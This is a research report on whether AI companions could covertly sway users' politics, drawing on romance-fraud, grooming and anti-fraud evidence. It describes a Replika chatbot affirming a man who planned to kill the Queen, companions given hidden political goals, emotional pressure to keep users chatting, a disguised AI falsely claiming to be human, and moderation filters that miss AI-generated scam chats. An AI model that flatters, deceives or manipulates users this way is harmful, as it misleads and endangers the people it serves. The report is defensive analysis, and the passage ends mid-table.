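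*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 30 tasks with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, yet talking to it made people's choices less polarised. This can happen because even a reply that mostly takes the user's side may contain an objection they had never considered. Someone who is already sure of their opinion has probably heard the arguments for it, so one new objection could affect them more than all the agreement.

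If that explanation is right, companions could be worse than ordinary chatbots in this respect. A 60-word reply that ends with a friendly question may contain only agreement, without the objection that a 400-word reply has room for. This is a guess, since these experiments did not use companions.

The studies also measured different things. A person can become less confident without becoming more moderate, and someone who is already nearly certain has little room to become more certain. An AI that argues for the user's opinion also differs from one that only praises the user for holding it. According to the research proposal, no long field experiment has adequately tested either possibility in people's everyday use of AI. For now, it is reasonable to think that a very sycophantic chatbot can make some opinions more extreme, but not that chatbots generally do.

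### The Windsor Castle case

Dukić and colleagues describe the long relationship between an AI "girlfriend" on Replika and a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient, angelic being guiding his destiny, and that killing the Queen would be moral. The chatbot affirmed what he wrote, though it did not explicitly advocate terrorism.

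The case shows that a person can form an intense bond with an openly artificial partner and take its approval seriously while planning an attack. It also shows how badly a sycophantic chatbot can fail. A human girlfriend who heard about the plan might have argued with him, called his family or gone to the police, none of which the chatbot did.

But the case cannot show that the chatbot caused the attack. Dukić and colleagues plausibly describe a personal fantasy that grew into a belief system through sustained affirmation, but he might have gone to Windsor without the app. Chat logs could show who first mentioned the Queen and when, but not what he would have done without Replika.

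A single case also can't show how common such cases are. Kirk and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people have used companion services. Among that many users, a few will plan violence whether or not companions make it more likely, and journalists will report on those few.

This was also not political persuasion in the usual sense, because his belief in an angelic guide was a delusion rather than an opinion he had weighed and accepted. The case is a good reason to make companions respond better to users in crisis, but it does not help much in predicting whether the widower's app could change his mind about a tram.

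### How well the evidence supports each route

In this table, "partly supported" means experiments with chatbots back some of the steps. "Plausible" means the mechanism makes sense but nobody has tested it in politics, and "weak" means the tests so far have found little.

| Route | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More exposure | Partly supported | Part of the effect of one conversation lasts for weeks, but it is unknown whether several add up |
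| A trusted source | Plausible | People start asking a sycophantic AI for personal advice, which may not extend to politics |
| Lower suspicion | Plausible | Perceived bias makes a chatbot less persuasive, but people also change their minds when they know it is trying to persuade them |
| Reluctance to disagree | Plausible for compliance, weak for opinions | People are polite to chatbots, but politeness need not change what they think |
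| Knowledge of the person | Weak | Tailored arguments have added little or nothing, though nobody has tested intimate knowledge |

In the week-long texting trial, more people installed the AI's app than the human's. This is evidence only about compliance, because installing an app is very different from changing one's political views.

Exposure is the best-supported explanation, but it depends on habit more than on affection. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening gives its operator as many opportunities to persuade them as someone in love with a Replika character. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that repeated exposure had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people thought a chatbot was.

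A bond may matter more when the conversation turns to politics, because strangers mostly decline to discuss it. The earlier estimate that a companion could change a mind for about $3 assumed that half of its users would go along with the conversation. That share could be much lower if users feel a friend has started campaigning, and no published study has measured it.

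## What warning signs did victims report, and would they show in a chatbot?

If an operator gave an AI companion a political goal, the user would be one of the few people who could notice, because hardly anyone else sees the conversation. Romance fraud victims were in a similar position, and many have described the signs that alerted them to the scam, or should have.

### The signs in romance fraud

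The table combines victims' accounts, many of them from Whitty's interviews, with official advice. *Research reveals online romance scammers' tactics, and how to defend against them* (Wang, 2023) draws on testimonials that victims posted on a website and on live conversations with active scammers. Kingston University tells the story of one victim, Dorothy, and CQUniversity's *Love-bombing and pig-butchering* describes how these scams work in Australia. The official advice comes from *Risks and Mitigations for Dating App Users Overseas* (2025) by OSAC, a US State Department body that advises organisations on security abroad.

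| Sign | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Love or very intimate language early on | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC |
| A move from the dating site to a private app | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC, Wang |
| Constant messaging | Whitty's interviewees |
| Excuses for not meeting | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC, Dorothy |
| Secrecy | OSAC, CQUniversity |
| Distance from friends and family | Whitty's interviewees |
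| Urgent requests | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC, Wang |
| Small requests that grow | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC |
| Guilt or threats when the victim hesitates | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC, Wang |
| A story that doesn't add up | Whitty's interviewees, OSAC, Dorothy |

Only victims reported two of these signs, constant messaging and distance from other people. OSAC's list covers what the scammer does, while victims also described what was happening to them. Judy, who lived for her morning email, told Whitty that her children were used to seeing her "buried in the computer". Others said they had stopped paying attention to everyone else.

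### What victims noticed at the time

At the time, victims mostly noticed facts that clashed with the story, like the American general who flew with a Nigerian airline. Dorothy accepted her partner's explanations each time he failed to turn up. Then he sent a photograph from hospital, and her daughter thought it looked wrong. Dorothy checked the address he had given her, found it was fake, and ended the relationship.

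More often, the victim noticed a warning sign and accepted an excuse for it. In the most extreme cases Whitty describes, women travelled to Ghana to sign documents for a supposed fortune, and men with guns held them in a room for a couple of days. They went home still believing the story and kept paying until the police told them it was a fraud.

Scammers can win over outsiders too. One of Ann's friends had kept some distance from the romance and doubted it. When the scammer sent Ann an enormous box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear, the friend decided he must be genuine, and Ann then started sending money.

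Most of the warning signs that victims recognised only afterwards were pleasant. Elizabeth fell in love in less than two weeks and thought she had found her soulmate, so the speed seemed like good luck. Cassandra Cross, who studies fraud at QUT, an Australian university, argues that the signs may look obvious in hindsight but scammers disguise them at the time.

The volunteers who spent a week texting a human and a disguised AI behaved similarly. According to Gressel and colleagues, some briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One participant became suspicious because the AI's answers were so nice and caring, which was also why the participant wanted to keep talking. The participant asked whether it was using AI to reply, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects.

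### Why the signs look obvious later

After the week of texting, the researchers told the 22 participants that one of their two partners had been an AI, and 20 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well we could have predicted an outcome once we know it. If so, participants saw oddities they had earlier excused as proof that the partner was an AI.

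I think this explains only part of the result. By guessing, participants would have been right about 11 times out of 22, and the probability of 20 or more correct guesses is below one in 10,000, so the conversations did contain clues. But the question had become much easier. During the week, participants would have had to wonder, without any reason to, whether a friendly stranger was a machine. Afterwards, they only had to decide which of two partners was more like one. The result shows that people can miss clues when they aren't looking for them, but not whether they overestimated what they had known.

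An experiment on child grooming measured this directly. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 526 students a short story about John, who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In one version, John behaves as many abusers do before the abuse, for example by hugging the players and having Robbie sit on his lap. A second version adds that a court later convicted him of molesting 20 children. In a third, he behaves harmlessly. Students rated how likely John was to be a child molester, from 0 to 100, and those who had read about the conviction were told to give the rating they would have given without knowing about it.

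| Version of the story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmless behaviour | 17 |
| Grooming behaviour | 31 |
| Grooming behaviour, and the reader knows about the conviction | 61 |

The grooming behaviour raised suspicion by 14 points, and knowing the outcome raised it by another 30. Students who knew how the story ended thought they would have been about twice as suspicious as the others were. According to a later paper by Jeglic, another team got the same result with 156 students.

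Even the 14 points may depend on one or two obvious details. In a second experiment, *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), Winters and Jeglic used a new version of the story in which Robbie no longer sat on John's lap and John no longer drove him home. The 393 students rated the full set of grooming behaviours at 17 and the harmless version at 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Many studied at a college that specialises in criminal justice, so one might expect them to do better than most people.

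These results are a reason not to blame victims or their families for missing signs that seem obvious in a newspaper report. They also affect how we should read the table of signs above, because people in happy marriages may also remember the kind of early declaration of love that fraud victims recall as a warning.

### Which signs separate abuse from ordinary affection

To find out whether a sign is useful, researchers also need to ask people in healthy relationships about it. None of the romance fraud studies described here did this, but Jeglic, Winters and Johnson did it for grooming in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors* (2022). They asked 411 adults who had survived childhood sexual abuse about the abuser's behaviour. Another 502 adults with no such history answered the same questions about a man they had spent a lot of time with as children, such as an uncle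 or a coach.

| Behaviour | Reported by survivors | Reported by the others |
|---|---|---|
| He was charming, nice or likeable | 72% | 75% |
| He paid compliments | 51% | 40% |
| He gave the child a lot of attention | 58% | 30% |
| He separated the child from friends and family | 29% | 2% |
| He told the child not to tell anyone | 44% | 2% |

Charm was about equally common in both groups, so it was useless as a warning sign. Attention was somewhat informative. Isolation and secrecy were far more common among the survivors, but most survivors did not report isolation, so its absence should not reassure anyone.

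The survivors knew they had been abused when they answered, which may have influenced what they reported. The instructions also differed. The survey asked survivors what the abuser had done to isolate them, but it asked the others how the man had spent time with them. The secrecy question covered the period after the abuse began, when a warning comes too late to prevent it. Still, these problems probably can't explain all of a gap as large as 29% to 2%.

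### Which signs would show in an AI companion?

A disguised chatbot that posed as a human date would show most of the signs in the first table, though some have become less useful. In 2023 Wang advised people to look out for poor spelling and grammar, but scam workers now use ChatGPT to correct both. A video call is also weak evidence that someone is who they claim to be, since the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described brief calls with a swapped face as routine. *Romance fraud hit £99.4m in 2024*, from Which?, reports that a Frenchwoman lost €830,000 to someone who posed as Brad Pitt using AI-generated pictures, including one of the actor holding a sheet of paper with her name on it. Refusing to meet is still a useful warning sign, because a chatbot cannot meet anyone in person.

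Many of the familiar warning signs would not help users spot manipulation by an openly artificial companion. Users already know that it can't meet them and that its photograph isn't real. The conversation is private from the start, so there is no need to move it to a private app. If the companion contradicts its own life story, that is probably an ordinary language model error, even though the same contradiction from a scammer may be a sign of lying.

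Other signs that victims reported are normal features of AI companions, so they wouldn't help a user tell a manipulative companion from an ordinary one. An AI companion replies at any hour, flatters its user, remembers what they said last week and may act like a partner from the first evening. Gressel and colleagues point out that the empathy and memory that make language models attractive are also what scammers exploit.

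Four warning signs should still be informative with a chatbot. This is an inference from fraud and grooming, because nobody has tested any of the signs on companion chatbots with a hidden political goal.

The first warning sign is that the companion brings up politics unprompted. Housing policy is a natural topic when a user complains about the rent, but a companion has less reason to bring up the mayor during a chat about dinner, especially if it does so repeatedly. People may be fairly good at noticing this, since participants in the month-long study of the companion Day often felt it steering them. The change of topic could be innocent if the app starts conversations with the day's news.

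One-sided claims are harder to judge, because a sycophantic companion will also be one-sided. But it will favour whatever each user already thinks, while a companion with a hidden goal will favour the same side with everyone. Two friends who disagree about the mayor and use the same app could compare what it tells them. If it agrees with both, it is probably just flattering them, but if it steadily defends the mayor to both, they have reason to suspect a hidden goal. A user on their own could ask the companion for the best case for the other side. A weak answer would be a bad sign, but a good one wouldn't prove much, since the companion could go back to being one-sided the next day.

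A companion might also discourage the user from consulting friends or outside sources. This sign has the best support, because isolation clearly separated abuse from ordinary affection in the grooming survey. It is worrying even when politics isn't involved. A remark that a newspaper got something wrong may be true and useful, but it is more worrying if the companion suggests that people who disagree with it don't really understand the user.

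Finally, the companion might appeal to the relationship when the user disagrees, much as Mark's scammer accused him of not caring. Emotional pressure alone may have no political aim, since several popular apps already use it when people try to say goodbye, presumably to keep them chatting. But a commercial motive is harder to see if the companion sounds hurt because the user plans to vote for the other candidate.

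A careful operator could avoid most of these signs by having the companion occasionally express mild doubt about one candidate, and only when the user brings up the election. Users would then have little to notice and might need to compare many conversations to find a pattern.

### Why even a good sign gives false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people use AI companions and 100 of these companions have a hidden political goal. The table compares a sign that is common in healthy use with one that is rare. The numbers are invented, though the rates for the rare sign are close to those for isolation in the grooming survey.

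| Illustrative sign | Seen by the 100 users whose companion has a hidden goal | Seen by the other 9,900 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembers the user's worries and asks about them | 90 (90%) | 7,920 (80%) | 1.1% |
| It discourages the user from discussing politics with friends | 30 (30%) | 198 (2%) | 13% |
| Both that sign and another equally rare one | 9 | 4 | 69% |

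The first sign is a weak warning because it appears in 90% of companions with a hidden goal and 80% of those without one. A sign's usefulness depends on the ratio between these two rates, which here is close to 1. If 1% of 10,000 users have a companion with a hidden goal, 8,010 users would see the sign, and 7,920 of them would have a companion without one. Seeing it raises a user's chance of having such a companion from 1% to only 1.1%.

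The second sign is 15 times as common in companions with a hidden goal, but 87% of the alarms are still false because there are so many more ordinary companions. If only ten of the 10,000 companions had a hidden goal, just 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. Nobody knows how many companions really have a hidden goal, and it may be none.

Two rare signs together are much stronger evidence, but requiring both would catch only nine of the 100. The 69% figure also depends on the signs occurring independently in ordinary companions. An app designed to be clingy might well show both, which would produce more false alarms.

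A 13% chance is too low to justify accusing a company of rigging an election, but high enough to justify fact-checking what the companion said or showing the conversation to a friend. Either step takes a few minutes and does no harm if the alarm was false. The friend may also spot something, as Dorothy's daughter did.

### Does teaching people the signs work?

A short lesson can make people much better at recognising fraud, at least for a while. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to three groups. One watched a three-minute video about five tactics that investment fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns and creating urgency. Another read the same information, and a comparison group got no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest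 in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one.

| Group | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offer |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 |

People without the lesson found the frauds slightly more attractive than the real investment. The lesson reduced interest in the frauds by more than two points and in the real investment by about half a point or less, so it mostly taught people to tell the two apart.

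Six months later, people who had had one lesson were no better at spotting fraud than those who had had none. A reminder after three months preserved the benefit, and by then the trained groups were no warier of genuine offers than anyone else. The lesson helped people with more financial knowledge most. Among people with less, those who had only read the text were more optimistic about the frauds six months later than the comparison group, so a leaflet may do harm that a video would not.

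*ShieldUp!* (2025) tested a game of the same name that teaches players to recognise online scams, and found a similar pattern. Players became better at identifying scams in a set of five scams and five genuine offers, and were still better 21 days later. At first they also became more suspicious of some real cashback rewards and shopping discounts, but this seems to have worn off.

These tests measured answers to questions, and recognising a scam is easier in a quiz than in daily life. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it examined whether older Americans who had already paid money to mail scams fell for fraud again. A random selection of them received a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service, and some of those people also received five more mailings, two weeks apart.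 The campaign reduced repeat victimisation.

The letter told people that they themselves had paid a scammer, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning. Other specific warnings also seem to help. Burke and colleagues cite an experiment in which past victims received phone calls warning them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, they were better at resisting telephone fraud, especially when the scheme was one they had been warned about.

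But a lesson that is too specific can mislead. A blog post for UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, argues that campaigns built on case studies can reassure a victim whose story is different. For example, someone who has read about a scammer posing as a soldier may feel safer with one posing as a surgeon. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a research review, suggests that training people to look for particular cues carries over less well to new situations than training their general decision-making. It also finds that researchers have largely ignored the long-term effects of such training in older people.

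The evidence from outside these experiments is limited. A survey by the foundation of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, found that people who were aware of certain schemes were more likely to have avoided losses, but they may have avoided losses because they knew more about money. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025), in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud*, write that there is very little research on what protects older adults.

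None of these experiments tested people who were attached to the person deceiving them. The fraudulent investments came from strangers, and turning down a stranger is not emotionally difficult. Some victims of romance fraud can step back and see the manipulation, despite the UK Finance post's claim that they cannot. Mark left when the story became too much, and Dorothy checked the address. Still, a lesson should work better before the bond forms. Most of Whitty's interviewees dismissed a warning from someone close to them, so a three-minute video would probably have done little for them once they were in love.

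For AI companions, a lesson about the four remaining signs would therefore have to reach people early, and they would need a reminder before each election. Researchers should also test the lesson on people with ordinary AI companions. If it taught users to distrust all political information from a chatbot, they would also reject accurate information, such as the correct date of the vote.

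## Which platform and bank measures have reduced romance fraud?

Figures from Britain and Singapore don't clearly show that any bank or platform measure has reduced the total amount of romance fraud. British victims now get back more of their money, and several other kinds of scam have declined.

Many published results are only counts of activity, such as phone lines cut off or calls to the police. These counts go up when an anti-fraud team works harder, but also when there is more fraud. To tell whether a measure works, we need to know what victims lost before and after it, preferably with a comparison group. Totals for all scams can also mislead, because romance fraud is a small part of them and can move in the opposite direction.

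### Face checks on dating apps

Face checks target scammers when they create a profile. Tinder's version, Face Check, asks new members for a short video selfie. Software then checks whether a live person is on camera, whether the face matches the profile photos, and whether other accounts use the same face. Tinder may review or restrict accounts that fail, according to GASA's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*.

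Match Group, which owns Tinder, announced early results for Face Check in *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025). Users' exposure to "potential bad actors" fell by more than 60%, and reports of bad actors fell by more than 40%. The company estimated exposure from a random sample of profile views.

These before-and-after figures reflect other recent safety changes as well as Face Check, so we can't tell how much the selfie contributed. "Bad actors" also includes spammers and bots, and Match Group did not report whether users lost less money. A scammer who courts one person for months may cause a very large loss while accounting for very few profile views.

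Tinder's selfie verification compares a user's selfie with their profile photos, which makes stolen pictures harder to use, but a scam compound could put a worker's own face on the profile. Match Group's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, called the check "pretty simple for a human to pass", according to a letter to the company from US senators Hassan and Blackburn. The company had received thousands of submissions with similar backgrounds, probably from a scam compound.

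Scammers can also move to an app with weaker checks. Bumble's identity verification is optional, according to Biometric Update's *Romance scams empty the bank account*. Internal documents obtained by The Markup (2025) show that Match Group resisted extending its tools for keeping out banned users to all its apps. The documents concern abusive users rather than scammers specifically, but a scammer could exploit the same gap.

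Social media accounted for 58% of romance fraud cases and dating sites for 42%, according to figures from the British bank TSB cited by Biometric Update. Even if face checks prevented 60% of dating-site cases, total cases would fall by only about 25%, and by less if the scammers moved to Facebook.

### Removing accounts and limiting new ones

Removing a scammer's profile protects future targets, but does little for someone who is already talking to the scammer on a private app. The dating site could still tell that person it has removed the account and why. Like the letters that reduced repeat victimisation among older Americans, this notice would be about the recipient's own case rather than fraud in general.

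A late notice can also be useful, because the average British case in 2025 involved almost ten payments. A warning inside the chat would come earlier, for example when a match suggests moving to another app. But the request looks normal then, and the target has little reason to suspect that match. These arguments are based on how the fraud unfolds rather than on measured results.

Since June 2024, Singapore's government has required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the online marketplace Carousell to disrupt scams proactively under two codes of practice. In 2025, scam cases involving the services covered by the codes fell by 36.5%, compared with 27.6% for all scams, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The police breakdown by platform suggests that these services accounted for about half of all cases that year. If so, cases elsewhere fell by only about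 15%.

That difference is some evidence that the codes worked, but scammers may have changed their methods in response. Cases in which they impersonated government officials more than doubled in the same year, to 3,363, and a scammer can do this by phone without a social media account.

Romance fraud cases in Singapore rose despite the general decline in scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* lists 852 "internet love scams", with losses of S$27.6 million. The police reported more than 900 in 2025, although losses fell to about S$25 million. Total scam cases fell by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026), but that figure doesn't separate out romance fraud.

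One possible reason is that account removals do the most damage to scams that need a constant supply of new accounts. Someone selling fake concert tickets has to keep finding buyers, while a romance scammer can keep taking money from a few victims for months. Also, some victims who reported a love scam in 2025 had probably met the scammer before the codes took effect.

Since February 2026, Singapore has also barred anyone from registering more than ten postpaid SIM cards, which should make it more expensive to run many accounts. The Singapore Police Force cut off more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. That figure only measures police activity, and the increase could mean that the police got better at finding these lines or that scammers were using more of them.

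### More cases and smaller payments in Britain

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives six years of figures on romance scams in which the victim authorised a payment to the scammer from a bank account. The table shows the number of payments per case, the average payment and the share of money returned, all calculated from the report's totals.

| Year | Cases | Payments per case | Average payment | Total lost | Returned to victims |
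|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,325 | 5.7 | £1,350 | £17.8m | 37% |
| 2021 | 3,270 | 7.9 | £1,197 | £30.9m | 41% |
| 2022 | 3,649 | 8.3 | £1,036 | £31.3m | 52% |
| 2023 | 4,160 | 9.5 | £922 | £36.5m | 63% |
| 2024 | 5,210 | 9.5 | £645 | £31.8m | 62% |
| 2025 | 6,335 | 9.7 | £637 | £39.2m | 67% |

Romance fraud cases and losses both reached a record in 2025. The banks' measures could still have stopped a larger share of attempts than before if criminals tried more often. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts of all kinds at nine British financial institutions that year.

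The average payment has fallen by more than half since 2020, while the number of payments per case has risen from 5.7 to 9.7. Scammers may be splitting their requests to avoid the banks' alarms. Some payment firms told researchers that fraudsters, in scams generally, asked for several smaller payments after the firms tightened controls on large ones.

The clearest improvement is in refunds. After refunds, victims lost an average of about £2,050 per case in 2025, down from about £4,800 in 2020, although the fraud now affects more people.

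The figures in the table leave out much of the money lost to romance fraud. Reported losses were more than £102 million in 2025, according to Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026), a public fraud warning. That is over two and a half times the table's total. Victims also pay in cash, by card and with gift cards, and tighter bank controls on transfers may push some of them towards these methods.

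### Name checks catch a different kind of fraud

Before a transfer, British banks usually check whether the name the customer entered matches the name on the receiving account. Suppose a house buyer gets a fake email with new bank details for their solicitor. The account belongs to someone else, so the bank warns the buyer that the name doesn't match. But a romance fraud victim intends to pay whoever the scammer names. If the scammer gives the account holder's real name and calls him a lawyer or a cousin, the names match and the bank gives no warning.

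The loss figures fit this explanation. UK Finance separates scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient from scams in which the victim intends to pay the fraudster. Diverted payments made up more than half of the losses from authorised payments in 2020, but just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from the second group, which includes romance fraud, rose by 35% in 2025.

The largest banks introduced name checks in 2020, so this is a rough before-and-after comparison between a type of fraud that the checks can catch and one that they mostly can't. It suggests that the checks help against diverted payments. However, the checks may have led some criminals to switch from the first type to the second, in which case the decline in the first partly caused the growth in the second.

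### Why victims override warnings

UK Finance notes that people who believe the payee is genuine are likely to go ahead with the payment regardless of what warning they see. Many victims have already dismissed worried friends and relatives, who are much harder to ignore than a standard message in a banking app.

Many victims also hide the reason for the payment. For *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, reviewed 60 confirmed romance fraud cases at six banks and payment firms. Victims gave misleading explanations in 42% of the cases, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the partner in person, and one produced fake documents.

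To the victim, this can seem reasonable, because the bank is delaying help for someone they love and answering its questions may feel disloyal. Carter's extracts show how a scammer can prepare the victim for this weeks earlier, as Dan did by making it seem normal to keep money matters from relatives.

Small early payments make romance fraud harder to detect. They look like ordinary spending, and once a bank treats a payee as trusted, its software is less likely to flag later payments. In one case the FCA reviewed, a victim made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000 without the bank noticing the pattern.

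But victims' secrecy explains only part of the failure. One customer told staff about sending cryptocurrency to a partner in the military in Iraq and showed them screenshots of the conversation. Staff approved the payment and missed the fraud in four interventions.

Since February 2026, members of Singapore's state pension fund have been able to name up to two trusted people who receive copies of important transaction notifications. A daughter could then see an unusual withdrawal without her father having to mention it, but only if he had named her before a scammer persuaded him to keep secrets. The scheme is too new to have results.

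### Delays, questions and police calls

A delay is most useful when someone uses the time to talk to the customer. In one case from the FCA review, a victim tried to make five fairly small payments to the same new payee in one day. The bank held the last two for a manual check and prevented further losses. Another bank's employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams and asked how they compared with the customer's situation. When the employee called again, the customer confirmed the suspicion of a scam.

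Other staff helped victims search for other places a partner's photo appeared online. One firm called a single victim 11 times over six weeks. Standard scripts did much worse, and a firm that relied on them had poor results in nearly all the cases reviewed.

These cases suggest that specific questions can work where general warnings fail. But the FCA selected only cases in which the victim had lost money, which leaves out anyone the bank stopped in time, so we can't use the sample to calculate how often a delay or a phone call succeeds.

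British bank staff can also call the police to a branch under the Banking Protocol. In 2025, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and UK Finance credits it with preventing losses of £58.8 million across all kinds of fraud. That sum depends on what victims would otherwise have paid, and someone stopped at one bank may still send the money through another. Banks told the FCA that the scheme can fail when the police can't break the fraudster's influence over the victim.

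Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who still believe the scammer after officers have talked to them. By February 2026, the police had issued 12 orders, too few to affect national fraud figures.

Victims may also pay in ways that banks can't easily stop. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that in at least 131 cases in 2025, scammers persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because gold is harder for the authorities to track.

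### Making banks pay for the fraud

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank's share is the bigger change, because banks holding a scammer's account generally paid nothing before.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the scheme, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the monthly value of these scams was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a reduction of about £73 million a year.

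This is compatible with the record losses in the UK Finance report because UK Finance and Frontier Economics date fraud differently. UK Finance assigns a loss to the year the bank closed the case, which may be long after the payment. Frontier Economics used the payment date and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make the periods comparable.

The scheme applied to all payment firms at once, so there was no comparison group. But the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions, and so had the most to lose, reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23% at most. Interviews also support the view that the scheme changed behaviour. One firm introduced payment holds, new detection models and clearer warnings after a review led by its chief executive, and called reimbursement "the main driver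 behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period tend to move closer to the average in the next, and the worst performers also had the most room to improve. Still, the 21% reduction is the best outcome evidence for any bank measure described here.

The evidence is much weaker for romance fraud. Frontier Economics' breakdown by type of scam shows that the value of romance fraud has fallen since April 2023. But the breakdown could not use the six-month limit, so it misses a larger share of recent frauds than of older ones. Someone whom a scammer began courting in the summer of 2025 might still have believed in the relationship when the consultancy collected its data that December. Frontier Economics therefore draws no conclusion about long-running scams.

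The scheme's rules also suit quick scams better than slow ones. Victims must claim within 13 months of a payment, whereas some of Whitty's interviewees kept paying for years. The scheme excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and losses through both have grown. International losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and crypto losses from about £59 million to £153 million. The crypto increase began before the scheme, so the scheme can't have caused all of it.

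If the scheme led scammers to switch to international payments, much of its benefit disappears. Frontier Economics first estimates a net benefit of £17–29 million a year, after the banks' extra costs. When it attributes the whole increase in international payment fraud to the scheme and adds likely savings on scams not yet reported, the estimate falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The consultancy still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

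There is little sign so far that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, which is a common objection to them. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and the PSR (2026) reports that banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Over the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money that the scheme covers, so refunds reduce the harm to victims even if they do little to prevent romance fraud.

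### What carries over to political influence

A bank can interrupt a fraud because the money has to pass through it. The transfer happens at a known time and for a known amount, and the bank can hold it while someone asks questions. A change of opinion doesn't happen at a known time, and there is no equivalent of a refund afterwards. Voting does happen at a known time, but officials should not have the power to hold a ballot until the voter explains it.

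Some political acts, like payments, pass through an organization that could check them. A bank could question an unusually large donation. A petition website could ask people to confirm their signatures by email the next day, which might filter out those who signed only because a chatbot had just asked them to. It would also lose some sincere supporters who never opened the email.

The table shows how the fraud measures might apply to a chatbot that poses as a human and to an openly artificial companion with a hidden political goal. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has tested the measures for this purpose.

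| Measure | Disguised chatbot | Companion with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Face and identity checks | Useful, unless a real person lends an account | Little use for the chatbot, but could apply to whoever pays for its messages |
| Limits on new accounts | Useful | Little use, because one app can reach all its users |
| Notices after discovery | Useful if they arrive before the vote | Useful if they arrive before the vote |
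| Liability for whoever profits | Useful if investigators can identify the operator | Useful, because there is a company to hold responsible |
| Name checks, payment delays and refunds | Only for donations | Only for donations |
| Staff who question the customer | No acceptable equivalent | No acceptable equivalent |
| Orders restricting the victim's account | No acceptable equivalent | No acceptable equivalent |

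Face checks would make it harder for software alone to run a dating profile. But they would not have stopped the 2017 Tinder bot, because volunteers lent it their accounts and could have passed the checks themselves.

Limits on new accounts might work better against political operators than against romance scammers, because operators have to reach many more people. The suspected network in Taiwan would have been much more expensive to build if each of its 294 dating profiles had required a different face and phone number.

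Notices could also be more useful in politics, because a voter who learns the truth before polling day can still reconsider without losing anything. If a platform discovered that an account belonged to an influence operation, it could tell everyone who had talked to the account who ran it and what it was promoting. Some would keep their new opinion, perhaps for good reasons, but they would at least know where the arguments came from. A false notice could interfere with an election, for example by labelling a genuine campaigner a foreign agent, so the platform would need strong evidence before sending one.

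Liability is promising because British payment firms invested in stopping incoming fraud once they had to pay for part of it. UK Finance wants technology companies to contribute too, since 66% of fraud cases involving authorised payments start online. The argument is reasonable, although UK Finance represents the banks that currently pay and so has an interest in sharing the cost. The political equivalent would be to hold an operator responsible for the hidden goal it gave an AI companion, along with any company that took money to promote a candidate through that companion.

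A penalty would have to depend on something an investigator can prove, such as a secret payment or an undisclosed instruction to favour one side. The investigator could look for either in the company's records and would not need to prove that any particular user had changed their mind.

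## Which safeguards in models, products and law address this kind of influence?

An investigator can search a company's records only once someone suspects a hidden goal. A safeguard in the chatbot could work sooner, by detecting the influence as it happens or warning the user about it. Developers already scan conversations for harmful content, so relying on those filters would be the easiest option.

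### Filters miss a scam made of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools that developers can add to a chatbot: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Sending real victims' chats to outside companies would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations. Each covered a simulated week, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and ended before anyone asked for money. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers also generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it.

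| Type of conversation | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
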